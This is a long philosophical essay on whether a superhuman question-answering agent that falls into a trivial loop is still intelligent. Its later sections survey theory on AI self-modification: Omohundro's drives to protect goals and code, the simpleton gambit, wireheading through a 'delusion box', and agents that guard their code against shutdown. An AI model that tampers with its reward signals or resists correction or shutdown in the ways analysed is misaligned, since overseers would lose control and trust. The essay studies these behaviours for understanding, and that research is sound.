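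How much reward the Solver loses by looping then depends on the environment. One environment might give half of its reward at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on, so almost nothing remains by step 1,000. Another might give all of its reward for a correct answer at step one trillion, and the Solver would get nothing. Since "one trillion" takes few bits to describe, the second environment still has noticeable weight.

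Still, a loop that starts late enough can lower the Solver's overall score only slightly. The environments' weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments have nearly all the weight. In each of these, nearly all the reward the Solver could expect without the loop arrives by some particular step. If the loop starts after the latest of those steps, it barely changes the score. But no general method can calculate how late the loop must start, because a short program can describe an enormous waiting time.

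The measure also distinguishes between two Solvers that produce the same printout. Suppose one overwrites itself after 1,000 steps regardless of what it has been asked, so it loops in every environment. The other gets stuck only on one obscure question. It loops only in environments that ask that question, so it may score almost as highly as a Solver that never gets stuck. An observer who watched both receive the question at step 1,001 would see no difference.

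The difference disappears if scoring starts after the loop has begun and neither Solver can leave it. Both then print 0 after every possible later history, so both get the same score as the constant policy "always print 0".

Even that policy scores above zero, because some environments give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and others reward it specifically for outputting zeros. Legg and Hutter's examples include a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins land. Always guessing one head is the best strategy. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small immediate reward, or climb it and get a larger reward on the way down. They use this to show the value of planning ahead, but an agent that issued the command "climb" at every step would do as well as any planner.

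A made-up example shows how strongly a score can depend on the weights. Suppose only three environments exist: one with K = 3 that gives a reward of 1 for anything, one with K = 4 that gives 1 for printing ones, and one with K = 10 that gives 1 for solving hard problems. An agent that masters all three scores 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/1,024, or about 0.188. The constant policy scores 1/8, about two-thirds as much. The real sum runs over infinitely many environments, so these proportions aren't a prediction.

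Critics can accept the general idea and still object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to relate intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that two agents can rank differently under a different reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program lengths.

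Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness therefore try to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). In the original paper, Legg and Hutter suggested testing the agent in many environments, working from short programs to long ones. They noted that testers would need to reset the agent between environments so that it couldn't learn the order and cheat.

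That precaution would determine the Solver's result. If testers reset it to its original state before each environment, it would have 1,000 good steps in every one. If they didn't, it would reach step 1,000 early in the series and print zeros for the rest. If the Solver had been overwritten, the result would also depend on whether the reset restored its program or only cleared its memory.

### Is the choice of test arbitrary?

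The behaviourist verdict on the Solver therefore depends on which stretch of time counts and on what testers may do before they ask a question. Someone might object that a real property of a mind can't depend on choices like these.

The best reply is that every disposition has to be specified by circumstances and responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dispositions separates the question of which circumstances and responses a word such as "soluble" refers to from the question of what it is to have a disposition. Whether something is poisonous depends on the dose and the victim, since chocolate can kill a dog in an amount that does a person no harm. Once we have fixed the dose and the victim, whether it is poisonous is a matter of fact.

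The relevant time window also depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust the Solver's answer to question 500 should care about its ability at step 500, while someone who needs a new answer today should care about what it can do now. A behaviourist can accept both that the Solver was superhuman then and that it can't answer anything now, since these claims don't conflict, and can ask what further fact we would be stating by calling it "intelligent".

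Behaviourists already choose test conditions openly. Sritriratanarak and Garcia, for example, require tests of learning to stay below the system's storage limits. They also require planning to be timely, because a system with unlimited time could find the best plan by trying every one. These conditions depend on what people want to find out about a system, and it is legitimate to state them in advance.

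A behaviourist can add that most questions about intelligence don't concern the machinery. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* compares dispositions like intelligence to a bank balance. Having money in an account means that the bank will honour payments up to a certain amount, hand over cash at a machine and so on. How the bank keeps track of this is a "wires and pulleys" question for technicians, and a customer can know everything worth knowing about the balance without answering it.

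This defence works well for the time window, but less well for the choice of what testers may do. Testers may fairly wake a sleeper before a test, but if they could also install a new program, any blank computer would count as intelligent. One possible rule is that the preparation must not supply the ability being tested. Nudging a mathematician awake supplies no mathematics, and telling the Solver to skip question T+1 supplies none of its later answers. But an engineer who restores the overwritten Solver by typing in a million lines of code supplies nearly everything those answers depend on. The rule should appeal to a behaviourist because it compares what goes into the machine with what comes out.

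But suppose the old program is still on a backup disk, and the engineer only has to type "restore", a command as short as "skip". If the disk is part of the Solver, the ability was there all along and the test is fair. Otherwise, the command brought the ability in from outside. The output is the same in both cases, so a behaviourist can decide whether the disk is part of the Solver only by stipulation, or by asking how it is connected to the rest of the machine.

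## What does a functional account say about the looping mind?

For a functionalist, whether a backup disk is part of the Solver depends on how the machine is organised, and we cannot learn that from its output. Block gave the best-known argument for examining a machine's internal organisation. He described a machine that would converse as sensibly as a person but, he thought, have no intelligence at all.

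### Block's conversation machine

Block imagines a typed conversation lasting an hour. English has finitely many words and people can type only so fast, so only finitely many conversations fit into the hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every one in which at least one side's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine then works like this:

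1. The judge types sentence A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B.
3. The judge types sentence C.
4. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and prints its next sentence.
5. They continue in this way until the hour is over.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it has every disposition a behaviourist could require in this test. But it only matches text, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

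The list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ conversations. The programmers could save space by storing a tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but if the judge types half of the sentences, the tree still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

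An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block answers that behaviourism is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute it. This seems right, but sensible conversation could still be a reliable sign of intelligence in any machine that people could actually build.

For example, a machine could add numbers below 1,000 by looking up each sum in a table with a million entries. For numbers below 10,000, the table would need a hundred million entries, but a machine that carries digits can use the same few rules for numbers of any length. Millikan (2021) notes in *Biofunctions* that a machine with a lookup chart has no general principle for getting each sum right.

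Dennett proposed adding to the definition of intelligence that a system must respond sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as its task gets longer. Block replied that this requirement gives up behaviourism, because it concerns what happens inside the system. He also thought it might exclude people, whose brains may only postpone this exponential growth for long enough to be useful.

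Another reply is that the machine does show intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to its makers. Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But he argues that if people build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's is, however much its parents contributed. The intelligence behind the Solver's first T answers is therefore its own if it worked them out. Block thinks his machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, so it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

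Block also considers a version of the machine that loops, and he still objects to the way it looks up its replies, not to the repetition. Suppose people can't remember more than two hundred years of conversation. The programmers could then store conversations that return to their beginnings after a thousand years, and the machine might talk forever without anybody noticing that it repeats itself. A being with a far larger memory would find this intolerably repetitious, but Block points out that it would find human conversation equally repetitious.

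Some functionalists reject Block's verdict. Pelczar describes a computer that replaces a person's brain. The computer looks up each pattern of sensory signals in a spreadsheet, sends the muscles the signals listed beside it, and opens the next sheet. On his input-output view, this computer would have the same kind of mind as the brain it replaced. Functionalism would then add little to a behaviourism that counts dispositions.

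### Can there be intelligence without good behaviour?

If Block is right, sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence, but it may still be necessary, just as a bicycle needs wheels even though having wheels doesn't make something a bicycle.

Block does believe that a mind can be intelligent without any disposition to behave intelligently. But his reasons are the older examples of paralysed people and perfect actors, and these show less than a defender of the looping Solver needs. He distinguishes a disposition from a capacity roughly as follows:

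- **Disposition:** if input i arrives, the system gives output o.
- **Capacity:** if the system is in internal state s and input i arrives, it gives output o.

State s might include working muscles, a wish to answer or, in a machine, intact fuses. A paralysed genius lacks the disposition to answer but still has the capacity, so these examples leave open whether intelligence could survive losing the capacity too.

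Whether the Solver has lost the capacity depends on what s may include. Block warns against allowing just anything. Jimmy Carter might have had the capacity to bear children if surgeons had given him a womb, but the actual Carter doesn't have it. Similarly, the overwritten Solver could answer questions only if somebody gave it a new program. Telling the stuck Solver to skip question T+1 seems more like replacing a fuse than giving it a new program.

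Block also mentions beings that cannot erase old memories and go senile within two hundred years. He says they can still be intelligent before that happens, and the same should be true of the Solver before step T. For the period after step T, he says only that an intelligent system's information processing must have a certain "richness". This perhaps involves general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more. The processing needn't resemble a human's, since he thinks it would be chauvinist to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently.

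But he doesn't say whether the rich processing has to be happening at the time or whether having the machinery for it is enough. He didn't need to decide this for his argument, because his conversation machine never has that machinery.

### Parts that work and parts with a purpose

A functional account can take at least two forms, because a part's "function" can mean what it contributes to the whole or what it is for.

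On an organisational version, a system is intelligent while its parts for learning, inference and planning are in working order and connected. This resembles the philosopher Robert Cummins's way of explaining a complex ability, which is to divide it into simpler abilities of the parts and show how they combine. Cummins's functions can't fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains, a heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood simply lacks that function on his account. (In biology, an "organizational" account is usually something else, which defines a part's function by how it helps to maintain both the organism and itself.)

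On a proper-function version, what matters is what the parts are for. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says a thing can acquire a proper function in roughly two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exist because they did it, or something else may have produced it as a means of getting a job done. Hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped and so helped their owners survive and reproduce, and tools are for whatever their makers intended. So a diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, and a can opener that can't open cans is still a can opener. Neander (1991) similarly argues that biology needs a notion of function that sets a standard, and that such a notion has to involve history.

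Millikan was defining function, not intelligence. Her idea, applied to the Solver, might be that a system is intelligent if it has parts whose proper function is to learn, infer and plan, even if those parts fail to do so.

Millikan holds that if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, nothing in the double would have a proper function, not even its heart. By the same reasoning, an accidental double of the Solver would have no planner, even though it could answer every question better than any expert. Millikan accepts that such doubles would lack purposes, but it is much harder to accept that they would lack intelligence.

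A thing can also be for something without being able to do it. Millikan says that a deaf ear still has the proper function of enabling hearing, though its owner doesn't hear with it. Similarly, a blunt knife is still a knife, and for cutting, but it isn't sharp. "Intelligent" seems to be like "sharp", which describes what a thing can do, rather than "knife", which describes what it is for. The proper-function version can explain why the looping Solver is a failed question-answerer rather than an odd printer, but having the function of answering questions doesn't make it intelligent.

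### Three Solvers, stuck, disconnected and erased

Suppose the stuck Solver's program is intact, and each 0 marks the end of a full attempt at question T+1. Each attempt takes a million steps of inference and fails, and the next proceeds in the same way. On the organisational version, this Solver is intelligent because its parts are working and connected. It is also thinking, because reasoning is still reasoning when it fails or repeats. On the proper-function version, its planner is doing what it is for, though unsuccessfully. If the Solver were instead looping between two instructions deep inside the planner, it would not be reasoning, and any case for calling it intelligent would depend on the parts it wasn't using.

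If its planner is disconnected, it matters which connection is missing:

- **Between the planner and the printer:** The planner may still be working out answers that never reach the page. This Solver is like the paralysed genius, and both versions can call it intelligent.
- **Between the incoming questions and the planner:** The planner has nothing to work on. Strictly, the organisational version now counts the Solver as unintelligent, just as an engine on the garage floor doesn't give anybody a working car. On the proper-function version, the idle planner is still a planner.

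The strict organisational verdict seems harsh if a single instruction would reconnect the planner, since someone might say that the Solver is only switched off. Millikan argues that the matter in a machine does not by itself determine which changes are damage and which are ordinary changes of state. Somebody has to specify what counts as normal input and normal conditions. For example, an explanation of how a washing machine works usually leaves out the repairman. Whether the planner is switched off or broken therefore depends on whether reconnecting it counts as normal input or as a repair.

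The Solver's history can show whether it is damaged. If the designers included the instruction to save power, the Solver is meant to go in and out of this state. If a power surge destroyed the connection, it is damaged. Proper functions therefore help describe what has happened to the Solver, even if they don't determine what it can do now.

Once somebody has erased the program, the two versions of the functional account largely agree that no intelligence remains. One version requires parts in working order and the other requires a planner whose function is to plan, but the erasure has removed both. A stopped heart is still a heart, but erasing the program is more like burning the heart to ashes. The hardware may still have the function of running the Solver, but the Solver is no longer there.

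### Paused or destroyed?

Suppose two computers each print zeros from a small background routine. On one, the Solver is paused. Its program, its memories and a half-finished inference are in storage, and the processor will continue from there if a "resume" signal arrives. On the other, somebody has overwritten everything except the routine. If nobody ever sends the signal, the printouts will be identical forever.

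A behaviourist who counts dispositions could ask what would happen if somebody sent the signal. But this test can mislead, as it did with the guarded and restorable Solvers. An engineer with an organisational view could instead read the contents of each machine's memory and trace which parts lead to which, without sending the signal. The difference between paused and destroyed is then a fact about the machines as they are now, whether or not anybody ever resumes the Solver.

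A complication is that a paused program is only a pattern of stored bits. So is a copy on a disk, and a printout of the code contains much the same information, yet hardly anybody would call the printout intelligent. The best reply is probably that the processor is ready to continue the paused program, while somebody would have to type in the printout first. A backup disk is part of the Solver if a routine in the machine would load it when needed, but not if the disk is lying in a drawer. Some cases will be borderline, such as a disk that is plugged in but that no routine ever reads.

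### Wang's five kinds of definition

Part of the disagreement about the Solver comes from people using different definitions. The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, analyses the main definitions in the field and proposes one of his own. Wang describes a person or a machine by its inputs, its internal states and its outputs, and distinguishes five views of how an intelligent machine has to resemble a person. They lead to different questions about the looping Solver:

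| Kind of definition | What has to be similar | What to ask about the looping Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs | Does it still go through states like a brain's? |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | Would a person print these zeros? |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | Which problems can it solve? |
| Function | Abilities such as reasoning, learning and planning | Do these abilities still work? |
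| Principle | The rule leading from all its experience to all its behaviour | Do the zeros follow from a good general rule? |

Calling a superhuman intelligence a system that beats people at almost all tasks defines it by capability. Turing's conversation game defines intelligence by behaviour. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) classes Legg and Hutter's measure as a definition by principle because the measure evaluates a system by a single general standard, even though it scores only behaviour.

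The organisational version is closest to Wang's function definitions, which treat each function as a rule from inputs to outputs that researchers can specify separately. Wang complains that functions developed this way are hard to combine, whereas the organisational version requires them to be combined already. The proper-function version has no place in the table, since inputs, states and outputs don't include how a system came to exist.

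Wang thinks the five views lead to different concepts, which often require different designs, and are not parts of one larger truth. Two people who agree on every fact about the Solver might therefore still disagree about whether it is intelligent, if one is judging its behaviour and the other its inner abilities.

### A system that no longer adapts

Wang's own definition, which belongs under principle, describes intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited speed and memory, and new tasks of any content can arrive at any moment, each with a time limit. It adapts by using past experience to predict the future and decide how to allocate its limited resources. Only the attempt is required, so a system can adapt even if the future turns out differently and its adjustments make things worse.

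Wang says that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which describes the two-line program that prints zeros well. A Solver that chose its loop might still be adapting, if it went on learning from whatever arrived and kept concluding that 0 was best. The stuck Solver isn't adapting if it restarts the same attempt with the same settings every time. Wang also expects an intelligent system to manage its time, and a Solver that can spend eternity on one question evidently doesn't. By his standard, the loop may therefore reveal a lack of intelligence that was there before step T, even if someone argues that the stuck Solver keeps the capacity to adapt because its parts are still there.

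In his 2022 paper, he writes S(t) for a system's skill at solving problems at time t, and S′(t) for the rate at which that skill changes. He thinks the rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Suppose the Solver's makers gave it all its knowledge at the start, and it scored 95 out of 100 on every test until step T without learning anything. Its skill would be high, but its rate of improvement would be zero, so by this measure it would have no intelligence even before the loop. In the loop after step T, its skill would be zero too.

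That seems too strict for the Solver, and perhaps for animals. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) object that bees navigate sophisticatedly and intelligently, using landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of their own movements, even though they rarely if ever lack the resources to do so. They also note Wang's answer that his condition applies to a system's overall situation rather than to every task. This helps the bee if it has to adapt in other parts of its life, but it wouldn't help a Solver that never learned anything.

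Wang says that an adaptive system's internal state changes without cycling. Taken literally, this would mean that a mind could adapt forever only if its memory kept growing, because a mind with limited memory must eventually return to an earlier state. He was presumably thinking of systems that run for an ordinary length of time.

### Does idle machinery count?

The main objection to the organisational version is that functionalists identify a part by what it does. If the Solver's planner never again affects anything, it is hard to distinguish from a planner that isn't there, and it is unclear why its presence should matter.

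A functionalist can answer that a part's role includes what it would do in circumstances that never arise. A fire extinguisher is useful even in a building that never catches fire. Pelczar makes a similar point about a radio's antenna, which could exist even if nothing else could send or receive radio signals and it therefore never interacted with its surroundings.

This answer works for some idle machinery but not all of it. Consider a program called Sealed:

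```
loop forever:
    print(0)
solver()          (never reached)
```

And another called Waiting:

```
loop forever:
    if a new question has arrived:
        solver()
    else:
        print(0)
```

Suppose no new question ever arrives. Both programs print zeros forever, and both contain the Solver's complete code. But a question would start the Solver in Waiting, while no input could start it in Sealed. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, could delete the last line of Sealed, but not of Waiting, without changing what the program would do on any input. The objection is therefore right about Sealed, and the organisational version leads to the same conclusion, because the Solver's code is present but not connected to anything.

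Millikan makes a similar distinction for proper functions. A human infant dropped into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. This response is hardly ever useful today, but she thinks it reasonable to say that it keeps its function. But she finds it confusing to say the same of a vestigial trait that can no longer do what it once did. The planner in Waiting resembles the infant's response, and the one in Sealed resembles the vestigial trait.

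The stuck Solver is a mixture of the two. The machinery it uses on question T+1 is active, because each step of the attempt causes the next, even though the attempt never produces an answer. If some signal could interrupt the attempt, the Solver's abilities to answer other questions are like the code in Waiting; otherwise, they are like the code in Sealed.

So the functionalist's answer shows that Waiting differs from an empty machine. That difference could be intelligence even though Waiting does no thinking while it prints zeros, since people remain intelligent while they sleep. A sleeper's intelligence doesn't seem to depend on waking up, either. If a mathematician fell asleep at midnight and died at four in the morning, nobody would conclude that she lost her intelligence at midnight because she was never going to use it again. It is hard to see, then, why Waiting's intelligence should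 depend on whether a question will ever arrive.

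## Would a superhuman agent rewrite itself into a trivial program?

The two-line loop isn't intelligent on either version of the functional account. Whether a superhuman agent would replace itself with such a program is a separate question with its own mathematical literature. The answer depends mostly on what the agent wants and whether anyone else can read its program.

### Why a capable agent would protect itself

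The best-known argument that it would refuse comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He calls a tendency a "drive" if a system will have it unless something explicitly counteracts it, and he thinks that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share several drives. In a talk from the same year, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argues roughly as follows:

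1. An agent that changes its own program may change everything it does afterwards.
2. It decides whether to make the change by its present goals, as it decides everything else.
3. A later self with other goals would pursue those instead, which is usually bad for the present ones.
4. So the agent will usually keep its goals, and will study itself carefully before it changes anything else.

His example is an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them. It would work against its old goal, not merely stop serving it.

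The argument applies to abilities as well as goals. A chess robot that wants to win as many games as possible has a reason to improve its search for good moves and no reason to delete it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot resists somebody who wants it to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, a Solver that wants to answer questions correctly would refuse to become the two-line loop, because the loop answers no questions.

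However, the argument applies only to abilities that help the agent achieve its goals. A Solver that only wants printed zeros would get just as many from the two-line loop, as long as nobody unplugged the printer. It might keep its planner to guard against that, but would have no other use for the planner.

Omohundro also lists exceptions. An agent whose utility function rewards it for having a different utility function should change it. An agent that is short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and show its new program to its enemies to deter them. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman. In the later article, he adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather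 have its goals partly changed than be destroyed.

He considers these cases rare and artificial. But in each of them the agent still judges the change by its present goals and finds that changing serves them better. An agent could likewise choose to become a trivial program if someone offered to advance its present goals enough in return.

### The simpleton gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, study an offer they call the simpleton gambit. A scientist whom you trust completely proposes an operation that would make you forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, but as intelligent as a stone. The operation might go wrong.

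Orseau and Ring's agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world consistent with its observations, gives each a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it. To let the agent modify itself, they divide it into a short piece of code and an imaginary machine that runs the code instantly, however much computation this takes. At every step, the code outputs an ordinary action and the code for the next step. The agent compares the possible next codes by predicting what each would do and scoring the results with its current utility function.

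If nobody else can read its code, the agent never needs to rewrite itself into a trivial program. Even if the best plan is to take action 0 forever, it can take action 0 at every step and keep the ability to stop. That ability may be valuable because the agent can't be certain which world it is in.

If the environment can read the code, though, acting like a simpleton may no longer be enough. The environment can give its reward only to a real simpleton, a program that always takes action 0 and always keeps its own code. Orseau and Ring ask how five kinds of agent would respond:

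| Agent | What it wants | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal over a fixed number of future steps | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | To reach a certain goal once, as soon as possible | Yes, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict each observation correctly | Yes if it already knows how its world works, unclear if it has to learn |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Yes |
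| Survival | To keep its original code | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent accepts if it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. Let p be the probability of this, and suppose that a simpleton would then get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while an agent that refused would go on getting its usual average, r. Orseau and Ring make the case for accepting as weak as possible. They assume that if the offer is a fraud, accepting brings nothing and refusing brings the maximum. The average rewards per step are then:

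- accept: p
- refuse: pr + (1 − p)

Accepting is better if p is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r = 0.5. In practice, an agent that refused a fraudulent offer would probably get its usual r, in which case accepting is better whenever p is greater than r. Under either assumption, an agent that already gets 0.99 per step should accept only if it is about 99% sure the offer is genuine. But under the second, an agent with very poor prospects should accept even if the offer is probably a fraud.

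An agent that wrongly accepts the offer can't recover, because a simpleton can only take action 0. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reinforcement-learning agent can be optimal in every environment, since an agent that always refuses does badly where the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts may get no reward for eternity where it isn't.

The gambit also breaks the usual test of optimality, which compares each of the agent's actions with what an ideal agent, one that knows exactly how the world works, would do after the same history. If the agent becomes a simpleton at the first step, the ideal agent with the same history has become one too. Both take action 0 forever, so the agent counts as optimal while running a trivial loop. Orseau and Ring therefore compare the agent with an ideal one that hasn't modified itself, but they admit that they found no replacement for the test that was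 free of problems.

A goal-seeking agent will agree to become a trivial program, or simpleton, if only a simpleton can reach its goal. Suppose it wants to see a green light once, and the light's owner switches it on only for simpletons. The agent will try everything else first. As its attempts fail, it gives more probability to worlds where it must become a simpleton, and it agrees once their total exceeds one half. The result doesn't hold for all goals, since some may be impossible for a simpleton to reach in any world.

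The prediction-seeking agent's environment will be simple if the agent accepts the offer to rewrite itself, and very complicated otherwise. An agent that already knows this accepts at once, but one that has to learn how its world works might not need to. Each wrong prediction rules out worlds with at least half of the remaining probability, so if the true world started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the agent makes only about ten mistakes before it predicts well. By the time it understands the offer, it may be able to predict the complicated world too.

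The strangest result is that the knowledge-seeking agent accepts the operation, since the simpleton it becomes will know nothing. The environment gives a rich stream of observations to a simpleton and a dull one to anybody else. Once the agent has learned nearly everything it can from the dull stream, only the operation offers more. The model measures knowledge by how many possible worlds the observations rule out, whether or not anyone works out which ones. The agent therefore values the data the simpleton will receive, even though the simpleton will do nothing with it. An agent that wanted to understand its world would presumably refuse.

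The survival agent can't receive a coherent offer to rewrite itself, because it would have to give up its original code to get the reward for keeping it.

The agents that accept are still pursuing their present goals, so none of this refutes Omohundro. But it shows that his argument can't guarantee that an agent keeps its intelligence. Orseau and Ring suspect that sufficiently complex agents will accept the gambit, though they present their results as informal arguments rather than full proofs.

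The offer may be unlikely, because somebody would need to read the agent's code, keep a promise forever and convince a superhuman mind that they would. A very capable agent may also be doing so well already that no stranger could offer it much more. A threat is easier to imagine. If people told an agent to accept a crippling change or be destroyed, refusing might be worth almost nothing to it, so even a small chance that they would keep their word could be enough to make it accept.

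### The delusion box

An agent might also get its reward without any offer, by wireheading, which means obtaining the signal of success without achieving what the signal was meant to track. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, who let rats press a lever to stimulate a reward area of their own brains. The rats pressed it without rest, lost all interest in food, water and sex, and died early. Yampolskiy lists an infinite loop of reward collecting among the dangers for machines, in which a system discovers one simple action that brings an immediate reward and repeats it endlessly.

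Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent wireheading with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At every step, the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The world's response passes through that program and becomes the agent's next observation. At first the program changes nothing. Three of the four agents they consider learn to use it:

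- **The reinforcement-learning agent** sets its reward to 1 at every step. It can leave the rest of the observation as it was, so it still sees the world accurately.
- **The goal-seeking agent** shows itself observations in which it has reached its goal. Its utility halves with each step it takes, so it prefers a quick fake to a slow success. If the fake takes 3 steps and the real thing takes 10, the box is worth using if the probability that it exists is greater than 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.
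- **The prediction-seeking agent** shows itself something easy to predict, which could be an endless row of zeros. It can then no longer see the world at all.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** doesn't use the box consistently, at least if it already knows how its world works. It wrote the program, so the output can't teach it much.

Orseau explains the last result to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He says an agent can easily fake a reward but can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He also admits that the 2011 version works properly only in a world without randomness. In a random world, it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. The agent would then be in an endless loop of one action, even though its observations never repeated. Orseau was then finishing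 work with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on a version without this defect.

An agent that uses the box leaves its own code unchanged and is as capable as before. Ring and Orseau then ask what happens when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent can only remain as it is or become a simpleton whose box always outputs 0. It can give itself a reward of 1 at every step if it keeps its code, but gets 0 if it doesn't. So the ideal version of this agent behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its code.

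A wireheaded superintelligence might therefore have a strong reason not to become trivial, because it needs its abilities to protect the box. But if it could set the box to output 1 forever before turning into a simpleton, and nothing ever threatened the box, the simpleton would also get a reward of 1 at every step. The agent would then have no reason to prefer either program.

The agents that blind themselves have a harder time staying safe. The goal-seeking agent may need accurate observations to notice danger, but it has to replace them to fake success. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for safety, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and use the box afterwards. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because learning about a danger may involve making some wrong predictions.

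Caution can also leave an agent stuck in one pattern of behavior. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. After enough experience of this, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it would never find out if the environment later became harmless.

### Reward signals and goals about the world

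Omohundro thinks that an agent can avoid wireheading if its goal is about the world. In his example, a chess robot counts its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it will stop playing chess and just increase the number, but if its goal is to win games, it will see that increasing the number doesn't win any games.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal and still uses the box, but this need not contradict him. They define its goal in terms of its observations alone, so an observation of success counts fully, wherever it comes from. Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function can also take the agent's own actions into account, which can prevent this kind of self-delusion. In the delusion-box model, the program that the agent sends to the box is one of its actions, so a suitable utility function could give no credit for success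 that the agent had programmed the box to display.

Writing such a function for a realistic goal is harder. Yampolskiy quotes two proposals. Daniel Dewey argues that an agent that tampers with its sensors will leave evidence in its history, and that a properly designed utility function will then treat those sensors as unreliable. Bill Hibbard defines goals in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, but concedes that the resulting utility function has no simple mathematical expression. Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

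Reward-seeking agents matter here even if simple ones can't become superhuman. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a reward-seeking agent may not be able to become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. That may be true of simple learning programs, but Ring and Orseau's ideal reward-seeker predicts what will happen to its own code and guards that code as carefully as a survival agent does.

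### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues separate wireheading, in which an agent corrupts the evidence it receives, from a change to the agent's own goals or policy. They show that an agent's attitude to such a change depends on how it evaluates the future, and they distinguish three types:

- **A hedonistic agent** scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
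- **An ignorant agent** scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself.
- **A realistic agent** also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self will act.

Suppose their chess agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and can use a bug to replace its utility function with one that makes everything worth 1. Under the original function, playing well earns 0.6 per step and moving at random earns 0.1. The agent can still make one good move while it replaces the function. Afterwards it will have no reason to prefer any move to another, so we assume it moves at random.

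If it keeps its utility function, its total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it replaces the function, its total by the original standard is 0.6 for the first step and 0.1 × 9 for all the later ones, which makes 1.5. The three types estimate these totals differently:

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
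| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to give everything the maximum score, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy can score higher by that agent's own measure. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whether or not it replaces the function, so it might replace it by accident and end up with 1.5. The realistic agent refuses to replace it, much as Omohundro predicts.

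After the replacement, the hedonistic agent's new utility function gives the same score to a brilliant plan and to the two-line loop, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and might be hard to stop. In a more benign case, it wouldn't care whether somebody shut it down. They leave open when each case would occur.

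They prove that any policy the realistic agent adopts will serve its original utility function as well as its initial policy would, at least in the situations that actually arise. Hibbard had shown only that at least one of such an agent's best policies never modifies itself. The newer theorem rules out harmful changes under every best policy, including one that breaks ties at random.

This seems to conflict with the simpleton gambit, especially since Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agents evaluate the future in the realistic way. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't respond to changes in the agent's program, and the gambit works only if it does.

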